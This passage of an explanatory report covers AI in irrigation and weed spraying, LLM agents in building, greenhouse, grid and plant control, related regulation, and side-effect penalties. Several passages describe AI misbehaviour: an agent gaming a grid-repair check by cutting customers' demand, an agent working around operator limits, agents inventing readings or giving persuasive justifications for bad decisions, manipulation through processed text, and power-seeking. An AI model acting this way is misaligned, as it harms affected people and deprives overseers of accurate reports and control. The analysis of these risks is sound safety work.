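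*Optimization of water-saving irrigation decision using dynamic spatiotemporal graph neural networks* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial on three maize and soybean sites in the US Midwest. A neural network forecast soil moisture for the next seven days, and the program irrigated when the forecast fell below the level at which the crop would suffer. Over two seasons, irrigation fell by 12.3% to 15.7% and yields rose by 3.5% to 4.2% compared with a fixed schedule that watered every 7 to 10 days whatever the weather. Such a schedule is easy to beat, and Fang and colleagues call the gains preliminary.

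Plants generally need to consume more water to produce higher yields. The actual water savings may therefore be smaller than the reported irrigation savings, or the crops may even have consumed more water, as in the example of the 80 units.

Some reported savings are much larger. *Integrated strategies for enhanced drought tolerance in tomato*, a review, cites a three-year trial in which a learned system saved about 33% of water without a significant loss of yield. The system deliberately gave the plants only 80% of their full water requirement, so at least part of the saving was probably a real cut in consumption. The review also cites a 56-day trial in which reinforcement learning used 55% less water than manual irrigation.

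Farmers could irrigate more efficiently even without machine learning. CropWatch's *Using Irrigation Scheduling Tools to Save Water Without Sacrificing Yield* describes four trials on Nebraska farms in 2024. Tri-State Livestock News' *Where artificial intelligence meets water stewardship in agriculture* (2026) reports that in a Nebraska on-farm study, a commercial scheduling tool cut irrigation water use by 29% to 43% in corn and 10% to 37% in soybeans, with similar yields.

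Unlike the other trials, the Texas cotton experiment in *Sensor feedback system enables automated deficit irrigation scheduling for cotton* measured the water the crop consumed as well as the water applied. In 2021, an automated method that responded to sensor readings from the plants significantly reduced both, while yields were statistically the same. The method did not use machine learning, but a trial of a learned controller could take the same two measurements.

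Even a field trial would not test for a rebound like the one in Kansas, where pumping rose because farmers changed what they planted. Researchers in a trial normally fix the crop and the area in advance. To detect a rebound, they would need to follow whole farms for several years after the farmers adopted the software. No published study appears to have done this, so a rebound from AI irrigation software remains a prediction, though the Kansas evidence makes it plausible.

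### Capping total use

A cap on pumping prevents the kind of rebound seen in Kansas, whatever equipment or software a farmer uses. Grafton and colleagues recommend combining a cap with measurements of where the water goes. Kansas has tried a cap in the Sheridan 6 area, above the same aquifer that the sprinkler subsidies failed to protect.

AgManager.info, a farm-economics site at Kansas State University, reports that from 2013 each farmer in the area could use 55 inches of water per acre over five years, about 20% less than before. NASA Harvest's *Decreasing Agricultural Irrigation While Increasing Farmer Profits* reports that pumping fell by 31% in the first five years, after adjusting for the weather. Farmers irrigated only 2% to 5% less land. Most of the reduction came from better water management and from growing crops that need less water, such as sorghum, the opposite of the change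 that followed the sprinkler subsidies.

The economist Bill Golden had predicted that the cap would cost farmers money. According to K-State Research and Extension (2023), it did not, because they made better use of rainfall and installed soil-moisture monitors, among other improvements. Golden's figures for corn compare fields inside and outside the area:

| Corn fields | Inside the cap | Outside the cap |
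|---|---|---|
| Number of observations | 20 | 11 |
| Water used (inches) | 10.3 | 13.4 |
| Yield (bushels per acre) | 218.0 | 220.6 |
| Cash flow (dollars per acre) | 375 | 360 |

The fields inside the capped area used 23% less water and yielded only 1% less. AgManager.info warns that this is not a statistically valid sample, and farmers who support a local cap may be better than average at managing water. *Groundwater Regulation and Land Market Outcomes in Irrigated Agriculture* (Lindamood and Sampson, 2026) describes the economic effects of such policies as still uncertain.

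A cap on pumping limits consumption only indirectly. In the earlier example, a cap of 80 units would have allowed the crop to consume 72. Keeping consumption at 60 would have required a cap of 67. A regulator therefore has to tighten the cap as irrigation becomes more efficient, or limit consumption itself.

At Sheridan 6, pumping fell by enough to outweigh any likely gain in efficiency. Even if crops had used 85% of the water before the cap and 95% afterwards, a 31% cut in pumping would have reduced their consumption by about 23%.

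An irrigation controller needs to plan for such a cap over its full period. A program that planned one season at a time might use 14 inches in each of the first three years, leaving 13 inches for the last two combined. The farmer could prevent this by setting a yearly limit of 11 inches, or by having the program plan for all five years and keep a reserve for drought. Under either rule, better scheduling would help the farmer grow more without increasing the total pumped.

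### Cameras that choose which weeds to spray

Most farm sprayers cover the whole field, including areas without weeds. In 2021, the American machinery maker John Deere released See & Spray, a more selective system. AgTechNavigator's *John Deere’s See & Spray saves farmers more than 31m gallons* (2025) explains that the system combines machine learning with cameras on the boom, the long arm that carries the nozzles.

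The software looks for weeds in the camera images and opens the nozzles that are about to pass over them. If a sprayer travels at 6 metres a second and its camera sees a weed 1.5 metres ahead of the nozzle, the software has a quarter of a second to recognize the weed and open the valve. Finding a green plant on bare soil is fairly easy, but in a growing crop the software must distinguish weeds from crop plants that are also green, and crop leaves may hide a small weed completely.

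John Deere's *See & Spray Customers See 59% Average Herbicide Savings in 2024* (2024) reports average herbicide savings of 59%, or about 8 million gallons of spray mix, on more than a million acres of corn, soybeans and cotton. In 2025 farmers used the system on more than five million acres and saved nearly 31 million gallons, but the average saving fell to nearly 50% in a wet season with more weeds (John Deere, 2025).

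Spot spraying saves less herbicide when there are more weeds. Suppose the machine sprays half a square metre for each weed it detects. If weeds are scattered at random with *d* of them per square metre, the share of the field left unsprayed is e^(−0.5*d*). That share is 59% at 1.06 weeds per square metre, 50% at 1.39 and 8% at 5. Real weeds often grow in clumps, which increases the saving because one spray can hit several of them.

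Spray mix is mostly water, so the amount of chemical saved is smaller than the number of gallons suggests. The 2025 percentage also covers only non-residual herbicides, which kill weeds that have already come up. Many farmers also use residual herbicides, which stay in the soil and stop new weeds from establishing, and they usually apply these over the whole field. If a farmer used equal amounts of both kinds, halving the non-residual herbicide would reduce the total by a quarter.

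These averages come from the company that sells the machine. A herbicide saving alone also does not show how well the machine controlled the weeds, because a sprayer that missed half of them would use even less herbicide. An independent trial would need to spray neighbouring strips of the same field with and without the cameras, then count the surviving weeds and weigh the harvest from each strip.

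John Deere also says that targeted spraying injures the crop less and raises yields by up to 4.8 bushels an acre. Less injury is plausible, since herbicide can damage the crop too. But 4.8 bushels is the best result, and the average gain may be much smaller.

### Missed weeds and herbicide resistance

Software that identifies weeds needs a threshold of certainty for spraying. In an invented example, spraying one spot costs 0.1 cents and a missed weed reduces the value of this year's harvest by 2 cents. Spraying is worthwhile if the chance that the plant is a weed exceeds 0.1 ÷ 2, or 5%. But if the weed's seeds would cause another 8 cents of damage in later years, spraying is worthwhile above 1%. A program that counted only this year's costs would leave too many weeds alive. The difference can be large in practice, because a single Palmer amaranth, a common weed in American cotton and soybean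 fields, can produce more than 100,000 seeds.

Missed weeds also matter in the debate over herbicide resistance. A few weeds may carry a gene that lets them survive a particular herbicide. When a farmer uses it repeatedly, the other weeds die and the resistant ones produce most of the next generation.

Suppose a field has 100,000 weeds, 10 of which are resistant, and the herbicide kills 99% of the ordinary weeds it reaches. The table compares whole-field spraying to spot spraying guided by cameras that miss 5% of the weeds.

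| Survivors after one treatment | Whole field sprayed | Cameras miss 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeds | 1,000 | 5,950 |
| Resistant weeds | 10 | 10 |
| Resistant share | 1% | 0.17% |

Because the cameras miss some ordinary weeds, resistant weeds make up a smaller share of the survivors. The ordinary weeds may breed with the resistant ones and slow the spread of the resistance gene. However, they also produce far more seed, so the farmer may have to spray more often in later years. A larger weed population also has more chances to produce new resistant plants. A weed at the edge of a sprayed spot may receive too little herbicide to kill it. If slightly tougher plants survive such doses year after year, resistance can build up.

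Neither method removes the 10 resistant weeds. Removing them takes a second treatment that kills in a different way, such as another type of herbicide or mechanical weeding. Camera-guided spraying could make a second herbicide affordable. Oklahoma Farm Report's *John Deere's See & Spray Cuts Herbicide Use in Half* quotes Josh Ladd, a marketing manager at John Deere, as saying that many growers reinvest what they save. Spending that money on a second type of herbicide could slow resistance. But if growers save money by dropping residual herbicides and relying on the cameras alone, more weeds will face the same few chemicals.

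No published field study appears to have measured whether camera-guided spraying speeds up or slows herbicide resistance in weeds. Any effect would be hard to detect yet because many fields have had only a season or two of this spraying, given that the area covered grew about fivefold between 2024 and 2025. Growers could detect resistance early by collecting seeds from surviving weeds each autumn and testing them against the herbicide.

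### Predicted harms across many farms

Other harms might appear only if learned systems managed much of a region's farmland. Developers might design these systems to maximize only yield. Earlier efforts to raise yields contributed to water pollution, soil erosion, new pest problems and the loss of wildlife. A system with the same narrow goal could repeat these effects faster, for instance by adding fertilizer whenever it predicted that this would slightly increase the harvest.

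One simulation suggests that AI can get more yield from each unit of nitrogen and still use more nitrogen overall. *NDRL* (2025) describes a pair of learning programs that decide how much water and nitrogen to give cotton, guided mainly by expected yield. Simulated yields were 4.7% higher than with the next-best method in both 2023 and 2024, while yield per unit of nitrogen was 6.3% higher in 2023 but only 1.0% higher in 2024. If both figures use the same comparison method, the programs used about 1.5% less nitrogen than that method in 2023 and about 3.7% more in 2024 (1.047 ÷ 1.010).

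The irrigation controllers tested in real fields had broader goals than yield alone. Ding's controller was rewarded for using less water, and the program that Fang and colleagues tested aimed to minimize water use while meeting the crop's needs. Environmental damage from a learned controller that pursues only yield therefore remains a prediction.

Water that drains from a field carries dissolved fertilizer into rivers and groundwater, and the available field evidence suggests that better irrigation reduces this nutrient runoff. *What's New on Ask IFAS* (2026), from the University of Florida, describes a study in south Florida which found that scheduling irrigation based on soil sensors and estimated water loss could reduce both water use and nutrient loss without lowering yields. The study did not involve machine learning, but a learned controller that avoided overwatering should have a similar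 effect.

This benefit has the same cause as the harm to the aquifer. In the worked example, the water returning from the field fell from 40 units to 8. If each unit still carried the same amount of nitrogen, pollution would also fall by 80%. But the concentration might rise, because less water would be dissolving the same surplus fertilizer. To find the net effect, an operator would have to measure both the volume of drainage and its nitrogen concentration. It is also still a prediction that a learned fertilizer program would increase runoff.

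If many farms follow the same AI model, an error in its advice could affect a whole region. Suppose 1,000 farms each misjudge how much nitrogen their crop needs, typically by 20 kg per hectare. If the errors are independent, some farms apply too much and others too little, so the average error across the region is typically only about 0.6 kg per hectare (20 ÷ √1,000). If all the farms instead follow one model that recommends 20 kg too much, the whole region is over-fertilized by 20 kg per hectare.

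A shared system also gives attackers a single target. Ransomware has already disrupted food companies, including the meat processor JBS and the American farm cooperative NEW Cooperative in 2021. Those attacks did not send false instructions to a machine-learning system that controls farm equipment. There appears to be no documented case of a shared farming model causing widespread crop or environmental damage, through an attack or an ordinary error.

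More than 1,000 See & Spray machines covered over five million acres in 2025. If an update made the software miss one species of weed, farmers in many states could have the same problem in the same season. A developer could reduce this risk by releasing each update to 1% of the machines first and counting the surviving weeds a few weeks later. At the 2025 scale, a faulty update would then reach about 50,000 acres instead of five million, but the other farmers would have to wait for any improvement.

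## Giving language-model agents control of physical systems

The controllers described so far could take only the actions their designers had listed. BCOOLER chose among 12 settings, and a camera-guided sprayer opens or closes its nozzles. A large language model (LLM) can do much more. It is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to interpret and write language and computer code. An LLM that can also use tools, such as a sensor database or a thermostat, and decide which to use next is called an agent. Researchers have begun to test agents on physical systems, mostly in simulation.

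### Instructions instead of a formula

An agent may get its goal as a sentence, such as "keep the building comfortable and cut the electricity bill", instead of a numerical objective. It then has to work out what "comfortable" means and how much comfort to give up for a given saving. The sentence may convey common sense that a formula leaves out, but the agent may also interpret it differently from the person who wrote it.

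The range of possible actions also grows. Suppose a building manager gives an agent access to the thermostats, the maintenance calendar and staff email. The agent could save energy by lowering the temperature, postponing a filter change or asking a team to move to another floor. A temperature limit covers only the first of these. If the agent can write its own code, nobody can list everything it might do.

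Designers can avoid this problem by restricting the agent's tools, for instance so that it can only request a temperature within a fixed range. This makes the agent much more like the earlier controllers, and most trials have worked this way.

### An office in Yokohama

The best-documented trial in a working building took place in early 2024 in a 322-square-metre office in Yokohama, Japan. *Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4 chose settings for seven heating and cooling units every two hours from 8 am to 6 pm. The model could set each unit between 18 and 26 °C or switch it off. People checked the settings, so the trial was closer to advisory mode than to closed loop.

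GPT-4 received the indoor and outdoor temperatures, the estimated power use, its earlier settings and their results. Workers also rated their comfort from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). In one version of the trial, a second model added a description of a floor plan that showed where people were sitting.

Compared with a fixed setting of 23 °C, letting GPT-4 choose the temperature cut electricity use by 48% without the floor plan and 35% with it. The comfort score improved by about 26% either way. Sawada and colleagues found that the savings remained after they accounted for outdoor temperature and the number of people present. But at most 30 working days were split among three methods, or about 10 days each. GPT-4 also chose 19 or 20 °C on some of the days they describe, so a cooler fixed setting might have achieved part of the saving.

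The researchers had already found an error in a preliminary test. They asked GPT-4 to cool four imaginary rooms to 22 °C:

| Room temperature | Cooling chosen by GPT-4 (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| 19 °C | 30 |
| 23 °C | 20 |
| 25 °C | 60 |
| 20 °C | 20 |

The coldest room was already below the target, yet it got more cooling than the room at 23 °C. Only about 30% of the attempts ranked the rooms consistently, so in the office trial the researchers ran each decision ten times and used the most common answer.

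That could not fix the trial's other problem, which was that GPT-4 sometimes switched off units near people who had sent no ratings. Without the floor plan, it had no information that they were there. All ten answers had the same gap, just as BCOOLER's ten neural networks relied on the same sensor. The comfort score also left out areas without ratings, so somebody who sat in the cold without complaining would not have affected it. With the floor plan, the system kept the heating on in an occupied area where nobody had sent a rating.

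The GPT-4 version dates from November 2023 and is much weaker than 2026 models. Newer models may not repeat its mistake with the four rooms, but they would still need data on where people are.

Few other building trials have gone this far. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of LLMs in heating, ventilation and cooling. Only four had reached the pilot stage, and none reported sustained use. Of the 15 that dealt mainly with control, 12 ran only in simulation, and two of the other three covered the Yokohama office. One study of a hospital's chillers reported a 1.9% energy saving over an expert's rules. It was described as a field study, but Neubauer and colleagues found that the tests ran in a simulator calibrated to the plant.

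### Crops in simulators

Growing a crop tests an agent's planning, because a poor decision may waste months. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) gave three low-cost language models a simulated year in charge of four greenhouse compartments. An agent could choose six climate settings and plant a crop under them, read sensors, and stop a crop early, which destroyed it. At the end, the agent recommended one set of settings, which the researchers scored by profit in weather the agent had not seen. They repeated this at 48 simulated sites.

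| Method | Score before experiments (euros per m²) | Score after a year (euros per m²) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 29.62 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 28.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.02 |
| Conventional optimizer | 29.34 | 33.62 |

The conventional optimizer started from a standard grower's setting, which scored 29.34, while the language models had to make their own first guess. The optimizer also improved more during the year. The agents planted in two batches, starting all four compartments together, so they couldn't use measurements from the season to change what they planted. Ding and Feng tested only cheap models and ran DeepSeek with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so stronger models might plan better.

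The agents' final settings also used more energy than the optimizer's and earned a lower profit. They used 147 to 160 kWh of heat and 78 to 91 kWh of lighting per square metre for each crop, compared with 95 and 116 kWh for the optimizer. The agents' total was therefore at least 225 kWh, about 7% more than the optimizer's 211 kWh. The score included the cost of this energy but not its emissions.

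*Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026) reports a better result. Its system, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, managed simulated wheat for 241 days without human help. It chose among 17 actions, which covered water, three nutrients and doing nothing. In four separate roles, the model summarized the crop's condition, proposed an action, reviewed the amount and assessed the outcome.

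The agents did about as well as a reinforcement-learning program in the weather and soil it had trained on, and substantially better when the location, year and soil were different. They also used only a fraction of the water and fertilizer. An agent that needs no training for each site could be useful on farms, where conditions vary so much.

The reviewer could raise or lower the proposed amount but could not cancel the action. If the second role proposed fertilizer that the crop did not need, the reviewer could only reduce the dose. An automatic check then confirmed that the action was valid and within its limits, but not that it was necessary. Letting the reviewer choose "do nothing" would be a simple improvement. The objective counted yield and resource use but had no separate term for nutrients that wash into rivers.

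Agents have also controlled real equipment on a very small scale. *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025) describes temperature control in a greenhouse measuring 50 by 50 by 60 centimetres, with a 100-watt heater, fans and a live plant whose growth makes conditions less predictable. Mistakes at this scale do little damage, but success is weak evidence that the same approach would work in a commercial greenhouse.

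### Control rooms and process plants

No published trial appears to have given a language-model agent direct control of a live transmission grid. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, which repairs faults in simulated networks. It can adjust generators, switch lines, control voltages and cut customers' demand. After each action, a conventional program recalculates the power flows, and the agent can try again if a problem remains. In one example, it disconnected a line, found the voltage too high at two points and lowered the generators' settings.

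Researchers tested a language-model agent on 39 failures in three standard grid networks with 14, 30 and 57 connection points. A good repair has to keep voltages within 5% of normal and lines below their rated load. But cutting demand is one way to clear an overload, so a repair that blacked out one district would pass a check of only voltages and line loads. A grid operator would need a separate limit on whose demand the agent could cut and by how much.

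Other grid projects use agents for analysis rather than to control equipment. In *GridMind* (2025), a language model decides which calculations to run and explains the results, while conventional software does the arithmetic, which guards against invented numbers. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) applies agents to planning and operational studies at RTE, the French transmission operator.

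A trial on a physical test loop for small nuclear reactors also ran in advisory mode. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o received 31 live measurements. The loop showed zero power output despite electrical readings, which could have looked like a fault, but GPT-4o correctly attributed the zero output to fully inserted control rods. It then advised moving the rods in steps of 5%, with a 30-second pause after each. This shows that a language model can combine many readings sensibly, but one demonstration is not enough to tell how often it would be wrong.

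Some researchers let agents issue commands in factories. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes agents that control modules of a production system through a digital twin, a software model that stays connected to the equipment. Every command must follow a fixed format. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) compares agents with PID controllers during disturbances. The study's software checks the model's answer and prompts the model again if the answer fails the check.

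These checks catch malformed or forbidden commands, but a command can pass them and still be a bad idea. Neubauer and colleagues call a similar risk in building simulations "executable but wrong".

Speed also limits where an agent can be used. In the simulated hospital plant, the language model took about two seconds per decision, which is fast enough for switching chillers every few minutes but too slow for fast control loops. An agent would therefore normally work in the supervisory layer, above conventional controllers and interlocks.

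### Official guidance and the law

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies says LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies' main concerns are that a model may be too unreliable for critical decisions and may produce plausible but false information. They add that developers usually build in some randomness, so the same input can lead to different answers.

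"Safety" here means preventing physical harm to people or property. The guidance recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, but it does not rule out letting an LLM choose an energy-saving temperature. The Yokohama trial would fit this advice because people checked the settings, while a version of GridDebugAgent that switched real lines by itself would go against it.

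The agencies add several practical recommendations:

- Operators should first ask whether an established tool would do the job.
- The plant should send data out to the AI instead of giving it permanent access to the control network.
- Logs should record the AI's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from those of staff or other machines.

All of this is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but the relevant parts do not apply yet. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic or in critical digital infrastructure. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.

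These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies that law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws, they start on 2 August 2028.

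Lewis Silkin also notes that not every AI system in these sectors is high-risk. An agent that only schedules pumps to run when electricity is cheap may not be a safety component, while one that decides when to shut a pump down to prevent a flood probably would be. An operator who gradually gave the first agent more authority could therefore bring it under the stricter rules. Many of the side effects in the earlier cases would probably not bring a system under those rules. Extra nitrous oxide from a sewage works, for instance, harms the climate but does not make the controller a safety component.

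### Microsoft's draft code

Some AI developers set rules for how their models should behave in any task. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models, meant to guide the development of models from 2027. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page document focuses on keeping people in control. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that Microsoft asked for feedback on the draft.

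THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that a model must fail a task rather than work around a rule. Suppose an operator asks an agent to cut a data centre's electricity use by 10% without using more than 50,000 litres of water a day. If the agent can find only a 6% saving within the water limit, it should keep to the limit and report that it missed the target.

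This would make written limits more dependable if Microsoft can train models to follow the rule consistently. It would not help with harms that no written rule covers, such as extra evaporation if the operator forgot to mention water.

### Penalizing side effects in general

Some researchers have tried to discourage side effects without listing them, by penalizing a program for reducing what it or somebody else could do afterwards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed one such measure in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*. It compares the situations still reachable after an action with those that would have been reachable if the program had done nothing.

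Suppose a controller has to warm a tank of water. Heating it quickly earns 10 points but cracks the lining, while heating it slowly earns 8 and does no damage. The tank can be warm or cold and the lining intact or cracked, so there are four possible states. The controller can still reach all four if it does nothing or heats slowly. After fast heating, it can no longer reach the two states with an intact lining. The penalty is the fraction of states lost, 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, multiplied by a weight that the designer chooses.

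| Action | Reward | Share of states lost | Score with weight 2 | Score with weight 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat quickly | 10 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Heat slowly | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With any weight above 4, the controller heats slowly, even though nobody specified that cracks are bad. The full method also counts states that have become slower to reach.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, uses a set of extra goals instead of states. It asks how much an action changes the program's ability to achieve each one:

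penalty = sum over the extra goals of |value after the action − value after doing nothing|

For the tank, the extra goals might be to store cold water and to hold water under pressure, each worth 1 if achievable. Fast heating reduces the value of the second goal from 1 to 0, so the penalty is 1. Slow heating changes neither value if we ignore any delay. The method also penalizes increases in a program's ability to achieve the extra goals, to discourage it from gaining more power than its task requires. In small simulated worlds, the method reduced side effects even when the extra goals were chosen at random.

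*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later extended these ideas to a much larger game-like world. It used a single random goal, and the program still completed its task with fewer side effects. Krakovna and colleagues rewarded programs for remaining able to do possible future tasks. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) also takes into account what others will be able to do, which is closer to the concern of a farmer whose neighbour uses up the groundwater. No published trial in a working plant appears to have used any of these penalties.

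Every useful action in a plant uses something up, such as coal, water or the life of a pump, so even normal operation incurs a penalty for side effects. Suppose normal operation earns 10 points and has a penalty of 0.40, while a harmful setting earns 12 points and has a penalty of 0.50. The controller's score is its points minus the penalty multiplied by a weight. It scores higher with normal operation than with the harmful setting only if the weight is above 20, but above 25 it scores higher still by doing nothing. The designer therefore has to find a weight between 20 and 25.

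A small measurement error can eliminate the range of weights that work. If the penalty for normal operation were measured as 0.42 instead of 0.40, the weight would have to exceed 25 to rule out the harmful setting, but the controller would already prefer to do nothing at any weight above about 24.

Using the plant's old rules as the baseline would help, because normal wear would then carry no penalty. In the first example, the harmful setting would have a penalty of 0.10 compared with normal operation, and any weight above 20 would be enough to discourage it. But a high weight would also discourage unfamiliar actions that are harmless or beneficial, such as spreading a cooling load over more pumps.

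A general penalty would also miss harms that the program cannot measure or predict, such as thinning boiler tubes. It can save designers from listing every harm, but the program still needs information about whatever might be harmed.

### An agent that notices and asks

An agent may be able to get some of that information from text. Neubauer and colleagues think language models are mainly valuable for connecting manuals, maintenance logs and other records scattered across a building's systems. Unlike BCOOLER, an agent could read a technician's note about a recalibrated chiller sensor and ask somebody to check the water with another thermometer.

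An agent could describe an unusual plan in plain language and ask people about it before acting. Asking would also draw on knowledge that is hard to write down as a list of limits, as BCOOLER's managers found. The floor plan in Yokohama suggests that extra information can prevent a harm that nobody listed, though the researchers chose to supply it without the agent asking for it.

No published trial at an industrial plant appears to have measured how often an agent notices a harm that nobody listed. Researchers could test this in a simulated sewage works by mentioning nitrous oxide only in the manual, then asking the agent to reduce the electricity bill. They could count how often the agent warned about nitrous oxide and how often it warned about problems that did not exist.

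False alarms matter because staff have limited time. An agent that acts every five minutes and asks staff about 2% of its decisions would send them about six questions a day. If a harmful decision comes up once a month, staff will answer more than 170 questions for each one that matters, and may start approving them without much thought. The agent could send fewer questions by asking once about each new kind of action and treating the answer as a rule.

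A language-model agent can invent a reading or give a convincing explanation for a bad decision, which may make a reviewer more likely to approve it. It is harder to test than a controller with 12 settings, and its behaviour may change when the supplier updates the model. CISA warns that attackers may be able to manipulate AI systems through the text those systems process. For purely numerical decisions, conventional optimizers are often cheaper and more predictable, and they also earned more in the greenhouse simulations.

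Neubauer and colleagues therefore regard an advisory role as the most credible next step. The language model would propose settings, and a physics-based model would have to approve them. An operator could give the agent even less authority at first and expand it in stages like those at Yokkaichi. An agent that can only read records and ask questions could not move a valve, though it could still mislead staff. The operator could review several months of its questions to see which harms it noticed and which it missed before letting it change a setpoint.
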